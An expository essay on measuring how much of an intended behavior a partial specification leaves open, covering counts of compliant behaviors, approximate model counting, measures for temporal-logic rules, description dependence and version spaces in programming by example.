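# Measuring how much of an intended behavior a partial specification pins down

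## What does it mean for a specification to pin down behavior?

A specification states what a system should do. It can be a few worked examples, a test suite, a formal contract, a reward signal for a learning system or a rulebook in plain English. Any specification rules out some behaviors and leaves others open, often more than its author noticed. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, thought that most systems probably cannot be specified completely, because only the system itself would be a complete specification.

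A *behavior* (or policy) is a rule that gives the system's response in every situation. The *target* is the behavior that the specification's author wants, or a set of behaviors if the author would be equally happy with any of them. A *partial specification* excludes some behaviors but not all the unwanted ones, and the behaviors it allows form its *compliant set*. The *gap* is the difference between the compliant set and the target. One can measure it by counting behaviors, by weighing them, by the worst loss they could cause, or by how much people who follow the specification disagree. These measures can differ considerably for the same specification, as the example of an alarm with three sensors shows.

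### An alarm with three sensors

The alarm takes input from a smoke detector, a gas detector and a service key that a technician turns during maintenance. Each input is either on or off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. A behavior specifies whether the bell rings or stays silent in each case, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible behaviors.

The owner gives the builder a short note. The bell stays silent when nothing is on and when only the key is on. It rings for smoke alone, and for smoke and gas together with the key on or off. That fixes five cases and leaves three open: gas alone, gas with the key on, and smoke with the key on. Each open case can go either way, so 2^3 = 8 of the 256 behaviors comply. Three yes-or-no answers would settle these cases, so we can also say the note leaves 3 bits open.

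These are counts of behaviors, not programs. If one builder stores the eight answers in a table and another writes a single line of logic, but their bells do the same thing in all eight cases, they have built the same behavior. Similarly, Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) considers code correct if the specification permits everything the code visibly does, whatever it does internally. A sorting routine goes through many intermediate arrangements, but none of them affects whether it meets a specification that mentions only the list before and after sorting.

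The measurement also depends on which aspects of behavior we choose to count as visible. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification*, point out that for software that controls physical equipment, the time of an output matters as much as its value. The 256 behaviors ignore time, so a bell that rings at once and a bell that rings after ten minutes are the same behavior. Suppose the owner cares whether the bell starts within a second, within a minute or later. Each case now has four possible answers (three delays and silence), so there are 4^8 = 65,536 behaviors. The note allows 1,728 of them, because it leaves three choices of delay in each of the three cases where it demands ringing and four choices in each of the three open cases. The amount left open has gone from 3 bits to nearly 11 with the same note, so a figure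 for openness can be interpreted only if the space of alternatives is stated.

### Too little and too much

The owner wants the bell to ring for gas alone, because that means a leak. Smoke with the key on means a technician is testing the detector and reading the result off a panel, so the owner doesn't mind whether the bell rings. Gas with the key on cannot happen, because turning the key cuts the power to the gas detector. The target is therefore the set of four behaviors that follow the note, ring for gas alone, and either ring or stay silent in each of the other two open cases.

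All four target behaviors comply with the note, but so do four unwanted ones that stay silent during a leak, so the note is *underspecified*. If the owner had written "gas alone: silent", perhaps to stop the stove from setting off the bell, the note would have excluded every target behavior and been *misspecified*. Fixing that would require removing or changing an existing rule, because adding a rule can't make an excluded behavior compliant.

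Several fields make this distinction under other names. In *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations*, Attie, Zaraket and colleagues (2013) call a specification under-constrained if it admits a bad pair of input and output, and over-constrained if it rejects a good pair. In their example, a function searches a list for an item and returns its position. When the item was in positions 2 and 4, the specification accepted 2, but a user who meant to use the function as a priority queue needed the rightmost match, 4. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Formal verification also distinguishes weak specifications, which permit more than one output for some valid input, from strong ones, which permit exactly one output for every valid input.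 This is a different distinction, because a strong specification can fix the wrong output.

Both faults can occur in the same set of tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that grades AI-written code by running hidden tests on it, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests enforced implementation details that the task description never mentioned, so they failed working code. Others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The second fault seems harder to see. Human engineers chose it as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found it in 4.1%.

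### Freedom that does no harm

Half of the alarm's compliant behaviors are good, and there is a case for leaving all of those available. The simplest circuit that does what the owner wants rings for smoke or gas and isn't connected to the key. Adding the rule "smoke with the key on: silent" would rule out that circuit without benefiting the owner.

Jaffe and Leveson held that requirements must distinguish the desired program from any undesired one, but that incompleteness may not matter if two compliant programs differ only in ways insignificant for the application. Under Leveson's later standard, a "sufficiently complete" specification must distinguish wanted from unwanted implementations only on properties that the designers and customers care about, and should otherwise leave implementers as much freedom as possible.

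Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, goes further and treats a large compliant set as a goal. Beck studies the shared middle layer of a system such as the Internet, where many kinds of hardware below support many applications above through one narrow interface. If two lemmas hold, whose proofs Beck only sketches, weakening the interface's specification never reduces the number of ways to implement it and never increases the number of applications it supports. Beck's ideal is a "minimally sufficient" specification, one that supports every necessary application when no strictly weaker one would. By that standard, a specification can be too tight even if everything it permits is fine. People have to supply the list of necessary applications, just as the alarm's owner has to supply the target.

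### Four measures of the same note

Suppose the owner has time to add one sentence to the note, either "smoke with the key on: silent" or "gas alone: ring". The two are equally good by count, since either one leaves 4 compliant behaviors, or 2 bits. But the first leaves two behaviors that stay silent during a gas leak, and the second leaves none.

Counting also gives every compliant behavior equal weight, but the process that builds the alarm may make some behaviors more likely than others. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied this for a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. A perceptron gives each sensor a number, adds up the numbers of the sensors that are on, and rings the bell if the sum is above zero. They proved that if the numbers are drawn at random from a distribution that stays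 the same when the sign of any sensor's number is flipped, the number of cases in which the bell rings is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1, where n is the number of sensors. With three sensors, "never ring" therefore has probability 1/8, compared with 1/256 if all 256 behaviors were equally likely.

The owner's note can go through the same machine. Draw each sensor's number evenly from between −1 and 1, and keep only the draws that comply. The note forces smoke's number to be positive and the key's to be negative. If gas has a positive number, a draw breaks the note only when the key outweighs smoke and gas together, which has probability 1/6; 5/6 of these draws survive. If gas has a negative number, a draw complies only when smoke outweighs gas and key together, so just 1/6 survive. The two signs are equally likely beforehand, and a compliant perceptron therefore stays silent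 during a leak with probability 1/6, although half of the compliant behaviors do. (Perceptrons can produce only five of those eight behaviors, another reason to state the space.)

The number of compliant behaviors grows quickly with the number of inputs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used seven inputs instead of three. They fixed 64 of the 128 possible cases, which leaves 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, compliant behaviors. A learner that picks evenly among these does no better than chance on the other 64 cases. Neural networks trained on the same 64 cases had the same number of compliant behaviors available, but they did much better when the target was simple, because random networks of that kind are much more likely to produce simple behaviors. Like the learner that picks evenly, they did poorly on very complex targets.

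We can also weight the cases. Gas with the key on never happens, so behaviors that differ only in that case are the same in practice, and the note leaves 4 distinguishable behaviors rather than 8.

Worst loss is the most harm a compliant behavior could do, however unlikely that harm is. If a missed leak has a loss of 1,000 and either choice in the other two open cases has a loss of zero, the original note has a worst loss of 1,000. Adding the sentence about smoke and the key doesn't change this, but adding the sentence about gas reduces it to zero. Jaffe and Leveson mention a real accident of this sort, which a count would have registered as one case among many. A test pilot commanded the landing gear up while the aircraft was standing on the runway, and the computer raised it.

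The remaining measure is disagreement between the alarms that two builders make from the same note. If each builder tosses a coin for every open case, the alarms will differ on half of those cases on average.

| Specification | Compliant behaviors | Unwanted among them | Chance that a random compliant perceptron is unwanted | Worst loss | Cases on which two coin-tossing builders differ, on average |
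|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's note | 8 | 4 | 1/6 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Note plus "smoke with the key on: silent" | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Note plus "gas alone: ring" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the middle row is correct because a perceptron's response in some cases can determine its response in others. If the bell must stay silent for smoke with the key on, the key outweighs smoke. The bell can then ring for smoke, gas and key together only if gas has a positive number, which makes it ring for gas alone. When builders decide each case separately, the first two cases don't determine the third.

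Real builders don't choose at random, so measuring their disagreement can mislead. Two builders who both start from an old smoke-alarm diagram, in which the gas contact does nothing by itself, will agree in all eight cases, and both bells will stay silent during the leak. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, call a decision determined when all implementations that conform to the specification resolve it the same way. They tried to estimate this from the agreement of three language models that were moving database code from one system to another. The models agreed on 83.8% of decisions with the full specification and 83.1% with none. Nearly all of the agreement came from shared habits, so the estimate fails, but the definition still holds because it covers all conforming implementations.

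Disagreement between implementations can still be informative when it occurs. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for open cases in the standards for 5G mobile networks. A case is a state of the receiving machine and a message that can arrive in that state, and it is open unless the standard allows exactly one next state. They excluded open cases that no run of the system can reach and those in which all the permitted responses look the same from outside. Experts upheld 185 of the 197 open cases that the researchers' tool proposed, and 60 produced visible differences between two independent implementations. In one of them, the same legal command with an out-of-date session number ends one session on one implementation and cuts the device's whole connection on the other.

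### Access to the target

The owner's note is enough to fill in the table's columns for compliant behaviors and disagreement. The columns for unwanted behaviors and worst loss also require the owner's wishes, which are not in the note. Without some access to the intended behavior, one can measure how much a specification leaves open but not how much of that is unwanted. Jaffe and Leveson give the example of an autopilot that may or may not be supposed to control the throttle. If the requirements contain no throttle rule, inspecting them can't show whether that is an omission. A system that infers a reward function from human feedback has a similar limitation, because the feedback alone can't show which reward function in its feasible set (those that fit the feedback) is the intended one.

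A reference program is one form of access to the intended behavior. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, counts an AI-written patch as a solution if it passes the relevant tests, and each issue also has a patch written by the project's developers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took test-passing patches from three AI tools and found inputs on which 29.6% of them behaved differently from the developers' patches. This figure is not the share of incorrect patches, because the developers' patch is only one acceptable behavior and the comparison counts every other acceptable behavior as a deviation. When Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand, 22 were certainly incorrect and 4 were correct. They could not decide the other 51 because the differences lay in details that the issue descriptions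 didn't specify.

A human judge can accept more than one answer. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes written by AI agents, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, so the figure applies only to first attempts. It includes rejections based on anything a maintainer cares about.

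The user who wanted the program can also answer questions directly, and Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is correct. For example, "remove duplicates" applied to the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could produce 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and only the user knows which is intended. TiCoder, one system Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. Each disagreement reveals a case the specification leaves open, and the user's answer rules out the unwanted candidates.

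Asking the user about every input-output pair takes time, and a program with unlimited inputs would need unlimited questions. *Specification Construction Using Behaviors, Equivalences, and SMT Solvers* (Attie, Zaraket and colleagues, 2013) reduces the number by having the user first state which pairs are equivalent for the task, then asking about one pair from each group. For sorting, two lists are equivalent if they have the same length and their items are in the same relative order. The method assumes that the pairs in a group are all good or all bad, and asking about only one of them cannot reveal a group that mixes the two.

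## How can the behaviors a specification allows be counted?

Counting compliant behaviors requires a list of possible inputs, a list of possible outputs and a way to tell which outputs the specification allows. Write A(x) for the set of outputs allowed on input x, and |A(x)| for its size. A deterministic behavior, which always gives the same output for the same input, picks one member of A(x) for each x. If the specification judges each input separately, every combination of picks complies, so

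number of compliant behaviors = product of |A(x)| over all inputs x

and, taking logarithms,

open bits = sum of log2 |A(x)| over all inputs x.

An input with only one allowed output adds log2 1 = 0 bits. The alarm had three open cases with two allowed outputs each, so each case added 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits.

*An Approximate Skolem Function Counter* (Shaw, Juba and Meel, 2023) proves the product formula for specifications written in logic and applies it to factoring. Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 31, and the output must be two factors whose product is the input, with the smaller first and neither equal to 1. The inputs 12, 16, 18, 20 and 28 have two valid answers each (12 is 2 × 6 or 3 × 4), and 24 and 30 have three each. No other input has more than one, so the specification allows 2^5 × 3^2 = 288 behaviors, or about 8.2 bits.

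Some inputs, such as 7, have no acceptable answer. If these are counted literally, a single one makes the whole product zero. Shaw and colleagues instead ignore what a behavior does on such inputs and give each a factor of 1. This keeps the count usable, but an input for which the specification's author accidentally ruled out every answer then looks as settled as an input with one correct answer.

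Zero causes the opposite problem. If the input can be zero, the same rule accepts 0 × 0, 0 × 1 and so on up to 0 × 31, which adds 5 bits. More than a third of the openness would then come from an input that hardly anyone would want to factor. To correct for this, one can weight each input by the probability p(x) that it occurs:

average open bits per use = sum of p(x) × log2 |A(x)| over all inputs x.

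If the numbers from 1 to 31 are equally likely and zero never occurs, the average is 8.2 / 31, or about 0.26 bits. If half the requests are for 30 and half are for 7, the average is 0.79 bits. The weighted average describes ordinary use well, but it gives a rare input little weight even if a wrong answer there would be disastrous.

The product is too large when a rule links several inputs. Suppose the alarm's owner adds that the bell must treat gas the same way whether or not the service key is on. Each of the three open cases still has two possible answers, so the product is 8, but only 4 behaviors comply. Limits on what a system can observe also link inputs. For a single yes-or-no output that depends on only some of the inputs, *Model Counting for Dependency Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2025) gives the count as 2^m, where m is the number of cases the system can tell apart minus the number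 whose answer the specification forces. A bell with no wire to the key can tell four cases apart. The owner's note forces three of them, which leaves 2^1 = 2 behaviors.

### Counting the solutions of a formula

A device with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion input cases, too many to go through one at a time. If the specification is a logical formula, a program can work on the formula instead. A solution is a setting of the formula's variables that makes it true. Logicians call a solution a "model", so counting the solutions is called *model counting*.

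The factoring formula has 28 solutions, one for each acceptable combination of a number and a pair of factors. This is the sum of |A(x)| over the inputs, whereas the number of behaviors is the product. Counting behaviors therefore means counting the acceptable outputs for each input and multiplying those counts.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a manager has a table showing which of n workers can do which of n jobs. There are fast methods for finding one assignment that gives every worker a different suitable job. The number of such assignments is called the permanent of the table. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions of any formula. *Model Counting in the Wild* (Shaw and Meel, 2024) also cites Toda's theorem that a single call to a perfect counter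 could solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of problems that includes deciding whether a formula has a solution.

Nobody knows whether an ordinary program can count solutions in polynomial time, that is, within a fixed power of the formula's length. The closest result so far, which Lance Fortnow discusses in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), is a computer-checked proof that Anthropic released in November 2026. It shows that no method limited to additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The proof doesn't cover programs that manipulate individual bits, which may be more powerful.

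An approximate count is much easier to get. The usual method adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires the number of "on" variables in a random subset to be odd or even, with a coin toss deciding which. Each solution meets the constraint with probability 1/2, so each constraint removes about half the solutions. The method adds constraints until few enough solutions remain for a solver to list, then doubles the number remaining once for each constraint added. If 12 solutions remain after 10 constraints, the estimate is 12 × 2^10 = 12,288.

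The estimate is reasonably stable because, for any two solutions, whether one survives is independent of whether the other does. The variance of the number of survivors is therefore no larger than its average. With an average of 12, the standard deviation is at most about 3.5, so a single estimate is typically off by up to about 30%. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes how ApproxMC, the leading program of this kind, reduces the error. ApproxMC adds only enough constraints to bring the number of survivors below a threshold, repeats the procedure with new constraints and reports the median estimate. The user chooses how far off the answer may be and how often the error may exceed that limit. For an answer within a factor of 1.8, the threshold is about 72 survivors. A factor of 1.8 is less than one bit, which is accurate enough for most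 questions about openness.

A cruder version uses the solver only to check whether any solution remains after the constraints are added. According to a lemma in *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), if a formula has at least 8 × 2^l solutions, at least one of them satisfies all l constraints with probability 84% or more.

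Tan and colleagues used a proof assistant to check ApproxMC's guarantee. They found small flaws in the published analysis, a slight bias in the program's random bits and a bug in the solver it relies on, all previously unknown to its developers. They fixed these and built a checker for individual runs, which confirmed 84.7% of those that produced a certificate.

Shaw and Meel tested six counters on 2,262 formulas from 11 fields, allowing an hour for each. Together, the counters solved 2,106. ApproxMC did best on projected problems, in which only some of the variables matter and solutions that agree on those variables are counted as one. It solved 1,041 of 1,182, and the runner-up solved 434. Specifications often require this kind of counting, because a formula may contain helper variables that don't affect the system's visible behavior. On the other 1,080 formulas, an exact counter solved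 the most, 811, and ApproxMC solved 715.

Shaw, Juba and Meel combine these tools to count whole behaviors. Their program, SkolemFC, makes two copies of the specification with the same input but different outputs. Any input that satisfies both copies is open, and an approximate counter estimates the number of open inputs. SkolemFC then samples some of them, counts the outputs allowed on each, and multiplies the average logarithm of these counts by the number of open inputs. In the factoring example, the sampled inputs 30 and 16 have three and two answers, which gives an average of 1.29 bits. Multiplying by the 7 open inputs gives an estimate of 9.0 bits, compared with the true figure of 8.2.

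SkolemFC solved 375 of 609 test problems, while a baseline that exactly counted the outputs for every open input solved 8. On some problems the baseline would have needed 10^230 separate counts. SkolemFC's formal guarantee is loose. With the settings used in these tests, the logarithm of the count could be off by 80%, and the estimate could fall outside that range 40% of the time. But on 158 small problems with known answers, the largest error was 3.5%. Shaw and colleagues want to use the count as a warning sign, since a very large one suggests that a specification is vague. They think an order of magnitude is enough for that purpose.

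### Systems that run forever

A lift controller keeps responding to buttons for as long as it runs, so it has no final output. Its specification contains rules such as "always keep the doors shut while moving" or "whenever someone calls, eventually come". Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words like "next", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, point out that either no system or infinitely many systems satisfy such a formula. The count is therefore meaningful only for systems up to some maximum size.

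Either runs or implementations can be counted. A run is one endless sequence of inputs and outputs, while an implementation fixes the response to every possible sequence of inputs, so only an implementation is a behavior. Torfah and Zimmermann recommend counting implementations to gauge how much choice a specification leaves and how much of it a new requirement would remove. Implementations are much harder to count than runs. For a size limit k written in unary (as k marks), counting runs is #P-complete, like ordinary model counting, but counting implementations is as hard as counting the successful computations of a nondeterministic exponential-time machine.

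Two other measures of sets of runs avoid the size limit by looking at what happens as runs get longer. Suppose a system has two signals, a and b, each on or off at every step. Each step then has four possible combinations, so we can treat a run as an endless word in an alphabet of four letters.

Finkbeiner and Torfah (2017), in *The Density of Linear-time Properties*, consider runs that eventually repeat. Each run has n letters and a loop from the last letter back to one of the n positions. With two on/off signals, a and b, there are n × 4^n such runs. The *density* of a rule is the limit, as n grows, of the share of runs that satisfy it. For example, the rule "a until b" requires a to stay on until b comes on. In half of the runs, b is on at the first step and the rule is satisfied. In a quarter, only a is on, and the rule must then hold from the next step. In the remaining quarter, neither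 is on and the rule is broken. The density d therefore satisfies d = 1/2 + d/4, which gives d = 2/3.

Density is informative when a run's first few steps are likely to determine whether it satisfies a rule, but many important rules aren't like that. Finkbeiner and Torfah prove that "always" rules have density 0 and "infinitely often" rules have density 1, except for rules that exclude everything or nothing. For example, "always a" allows two letters at each step and "always a or b" allows three, but both have density 0 because a random run will eventually break either one.

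*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) uses a growth rate instead. GR(1) formulas are a class of temporal rules often used to build controllers automatically, because the construction is fast enough to be practical. They combine conditions on the first step, "always" rules about the current and next step, and "infinitely often" rules. The measure is the Hausdorff dimension, a notion of size from the geometry of fractals. For an "always" rule that concerns one step at a time, it is the logarithm of the number of allowed letters, to the base of the total number of letters. "Always a" allows 2 letters of 4, so 2^n of the 4^n possible beginnings of length n are allowed, and the dimension is log4 2 = 1/2. "Always a or b" has dimension log4 3, or about 0.79, so the measure distinguishes the two rules even though both have density 0.

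| Rule | Density | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 |
| Always a | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always a or b | 0 | 0.79 |
| Eventually, a forever | 0 | 0.5 |
| a until b | 2/3 | 1 |
| Infinitely often a | 1 | 1 |

"Eventually, a forever" excludes no finite beginning, because a can always come on later and stay on. Its dimension is still 1/2, because dimension depends on the choices left once a run has settled into its long-term pattern. "Infinitely often a" excludes no finite beginning either. A run can satisfy it by having a on at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with no restriction on the steps in between. These forced steps become so rare that the growth rate stays at its maximum, so both measures have the same value for "infinitely often a" as for no rule at all.

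Cavezza and colleagues fix this by adding a second number, the dimension of the runs that the "infinitely often" rules exclude. "Infinitely often a" excludes the runs in which a eventually stays off forever. Once a stays off, these runs have two letters available at each step, so the rule's measure is (1, 1/2). "Infinitely often a or b" excludes only the runs in which both signals eventually stay off forever, so its measure is (1, 0). When two rules have the same first number, the one with the smaller second number is weaker.

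They tested the measure on assumptions about a controller's environment. When no controller can meet its specification in every possible environment, engineers add assumptions about the environment until one can. They prefer weak assumptions, which hold in more environments. The standard test for weakness is logical implication, but often neither of two assumptions implies the other. In a lift with three floors, for example, neither "someone presses button 1 infinitely often" nor "someone presses button 2 or 3 infinitely often" implies the other. Their measures are (0.7925, 0.695) and (0.7925, 0.5975), so the second is weaker, as one would expect, since either of two buttons can satisfy it.

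On a protocol for devices that share a communication bus, implication ordered 63.9% of 36 pairs of assumptions in the two-device version, and the new measure separated 88.9%. In the four-device version, implication ordered 69.1% of 136 pairs, and the measure separated 79.4%. The measure may not order the additional pairs correctly, because the researchers checked those only by judging whether the order made sense in a few examples. The computation took under a minute per formula in the small cases and 15 hours for all 158 formulas in the eight-device version.

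If one specification implies another, its dimension is never higher, but the two dimensions can be equal even when the first specification is stricter. With a single signal, "always stopped" is stricter than "once stopped, always stopped", which also allows the system to run for a while first. Both have dimension 0, because even the second rule allows only n + 1 beginnings of length n, which isn't exponential growth. Cavezza and colleagues prove that such ties can't occur between "always" rules if the weaker one lets the system get from any situation to any other. They add that hand-written assumptions about an environment typically meet this condition.

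### How the description changes the count

All these measures depend on how one describes the system, which is the main objection to them. Counting behaviors instead of programs doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to list the possible outputs. Suppose one travel policy requires taking the train and another requires taking the bus or a bicycle. If the options are train, bus and bicycle, the first policy allows one choice and the second allows two. If the list instead counts five train departures separately, the first allows five and the second still allows two, so the order reverses even though the policies haven't changed.

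Inputs that a specification never mentions can also change the count. If the alarm has a fourth sensor that has nothing to do with the owner's note, each open case becomes two, so the count goes from 8 to 64 and the open bits from 3 to 6. Similarly, the dimension of "always a" is 0 if a is the only signal, 1/2 with one unused signal and 2/3 with two. An irrelevant input doesn't change the weighted average of open bits, because it splits each case's probability between two new cases with the same allowed outputs. A finer list of outputs can still change that average.

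Probability theorists ran into the same difficulty. *Measure Selection* (2013) criticizes one way of choosing probabilities, the center of mass, because its answers depend on which unmentioned variables one assumes to exist. Another method, maximum entropy, avoids this problem but still gives different answers when someone describes the same situation in different terms. In an example from Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, nothing is known about an object. If the vocabulary has only the word "colorful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colorful. If the vocabulary instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colorful" means at least one of these, the probability is 7/8, because seven of the eight combinations include a color.

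Halpern and Koller then prove that no method avoids this. They call a re-description faithful if it preserves which sets of possibilities contain which others. Suppose we know only that some possibility lies in a set T, and we want a method whose answers stay the same under every faithful re-description. If everything in T has a certain property, the method can give that property probability 1, and if nothing in T has it, probability 0. In any other case, it can only bound the probability between 0 and 1. When T is a compliant set, "all compliant behaviors are acceptable" and "none are" therefore hold under any faithful re-description, but "half are" is true only relative to a particular list of behaviors.

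Comparisons between nested specifications hold for the same reason. Adding a rule to a specification produces a compliant set that lies inside the original one under every faithful description, so the count can't be larger. The size of any reduction depends on the description. If a policy allows the train or the bus, banning the bus removes one of two options, or one of six if the description lists five trains. A coarser description, which merges possibilities, can hide the difference but can't reverse it. For example, adding "ring within a minute" tightens the alarm's specification but doesn't change a count that ignores time.

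For specifications that aren't nested, a count needs an agreed vocabulary. As a compromise for probabilities, Halpern and Koller suggest accepting that the choice of language carries information, and requiring answers to stay the same only under re-descriptions that make sense for the problem. For example, a travel office that cares about cost could treat the five trains as one option if they have the same fare, and as five if they don't.

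## How many programs fit a set of examples or tests?

In *programming by example*, a person supplies a few inputs with the outputs they want, and a tool searches a fixed programming language for a program that produces those outputs. The candidates to count are the programs in that language. Those that give the right output for every example form the *version space*, which is the compliant set within the language.

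FlashFill, a tool of this kind, has been part of Microsoft Excel since 2013. If a user types "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger" in a column of first names, FlashFill fills in "Mr. Simon" beside "Simon" and so on down the column. Gulwani (2011) described the algorithm in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*. FlashFill's programs join pieces of text, each either fixed or copied from the input, and can also use conditions and loops.

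Even in this small language, a huge number of programs fit a single example. The "M" in "Mr. Roger" has to be fixed text, because "Roger" contains no M, but the "r" could be fixed text or a letter taken from the name. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) reports that FlashFill finds more than 1,000 ways to get that "r" out of "Roger", such as counting from the start or the end of the name, and more than 10,000 ways to get "Roger" itself. These choices multiply, so more than 10 million programs fit the example. For tasks that also look things up in tables, the number can exceed 10^20, and *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017) puts it at around 10^100 for some realistic tasks.

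### Storing programs without listing them

No computer could hold a list of 10^20 programs, so FlashFill stores the parts that programs share. In one of Gulwani's examples, the user wants to turn "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709". The output has 12 characters, and a program can start a new piece at any of the 11 gaps between them, so there are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to divide the output into pieces. These divisions share only 78 possible pieces: 12 of one character, 11 of two, and so on up to one of twelve.

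FlashFill therefore builds a graph with 13 points, one for each position in the output including both ends, and 78 arrows, one for each stretch. It stores every way of producing a stretch on that stretch's arrow. A program is a route from the first point to the last, with one stored way chosen for each arrow along it.

FlashFill also saves space within each arrow. To cut a piece out of the input, a program needs a rule for where to start and a rule for where to stop, and any suitable start rule works with any suitable stop rule. If there are 100 of each, FlashFill stores 200 rules to represent 10,000 ways of cutting.

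The graph also makes counting easy. Suppose the output is "ab", and there are three ways to produce "a", two ways to produce "b" and four ways to produce "ab" in one piece. Then 3 × 2 + 4 = 10 programs fit. For a longer output, the tool works from left to right. At each point, it multiplies the number of ways to produce each incoming arrow's piece of the output by the number of programs that reach the arrow's start, then adds up the results.

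A second example gives a second graph, and the tool combines the two, keeping only the routes and rules that work for both examples. If none work for both, it puts the examples in separate groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart, such as whether a phone number has an area code.

### What one example leaves

Researchers can count every program in a version space if the language is small enough. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, built a tool that writes Scala programs by chaining operations. For the task of finding the median of a list of numbers, they gave it 20 operations and counted chains of up to four. Of the 71,211 valid programs, 1,663 fit the first example.

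If a user can answer only yes or no, each answer divides the remaining programs into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group survives. Ten answers can separate at most 2^10 = 1,024 programs and eleven can separate 2,048, so picking one program out of 1,663 may take 11 or more answers. The table gives the same calculation for other tasks. Its last column shows how many candidate programs, including the final correct one, the tool showed an expert who replied to each wrong candidate with new examples.

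| Task | Valid programs | Programs that fit the first example | Yes/no answers needed, at least | Candidates shown to an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of a list | 71,211 | 1,663 | 11 | 6 |
| Most frequent pair of letters | 118,261 | 674 | 10 | 4 |
| Histogram of a list | 4,208 | 37 | 6 | 3 |
| Number of non-empty lines | 1,664 | 29 | 5 | 2 |
| Number of hashtags in a stream | 11,527 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

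The size of a language is a poor predictor of how many programs remain after an example. One example cut 11,527 hashtag programs to 2, but cut the 1,664 line-counting programs only to 29. The expert needed fewer than 11 rounds for the median because each example gives a whole output, which can rule out far more than half of the candidates. The expert also knew the target program and could choose examples to suit it.

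These counts overstate the number of behaviors, because different programs can behave the same way. For example, adding a step that reverses a list twice changes the program but not its behavior. Peleg and colleagues prove that no set of examples can rule out an operation that appears in at least one program equivalent to the target. In their study of 32 developers, all 11 who did the histogram task using only examples ended with a working program, but 10 of the programs weren't the intended one, and many contained a useless step. A useless step matters to someone who has to maintain the code, but it doesn't leave any behavior unspecified. The counts are also too low in one respect, because they leave out programs longer than the target, which a tool that doesn't know the target would have to consider.

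### Asking about a difference

Instead of waiting for the user to think of a good example, a tool can look for one. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, did this for short programs without loops. The method repeats four steps:

1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits them, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs. This is a *distinguishing input*.
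3. Ask for the correct output on that input.
4. Add the answer to the examples and start again.

If the example turns "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", the first program might write "Mr. " before every name, and the second might write "M", the last letter of the name, a period, a space and the name. Both fit the example, but the first turns "Simon" into "Mr. Simon" and the second turns it into "Mn. Simon", so "Simon" is a distinguishing input. When the user answers "Mr. Simon", that rules out the second program and every other program that gets "Simon" wrong.

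The loop ends when a constraint solver shows that step 2 is impossible. All the remaining programs then behave the same way, however many there are. If the language contains the target, that behavior is the target. If it doesn't, the loop either runs out of programs or ends with a wrong one that happened to match every answer.

The answers can come from a program instead of a person. Jha and colleagues also used the method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does, and running the malware gives the correct output.

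A distinguishing input always removes at least one program, but it may remove only one. Lecture slides by Xiong, *交互式程序综合中的问题选择* ("Question selection in interactive program synthesis"), give an example. The program must have the form "x is greater than some whole number", be false for 0 and be true for 1,000, which leaves 1,000 candidates, from "x > 0" to "x > 999". If the tool asks about x = 1 and the answer is "false", that removes only "x > 0", and continuing with 2, 3, 4 and so on might take 999 questions. If the tool asks about 500 first, either answer removes half of the candidates, and ten questions chosen this way are always enough.

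A natural rule is therefore to choose the input whose least helpful answer leaves the fewest programs. With 10^20 programs, the tool can't check how each input would divide them. In *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020) deal with this by drawing a random sample from the version space, weighted toward likelier programs.

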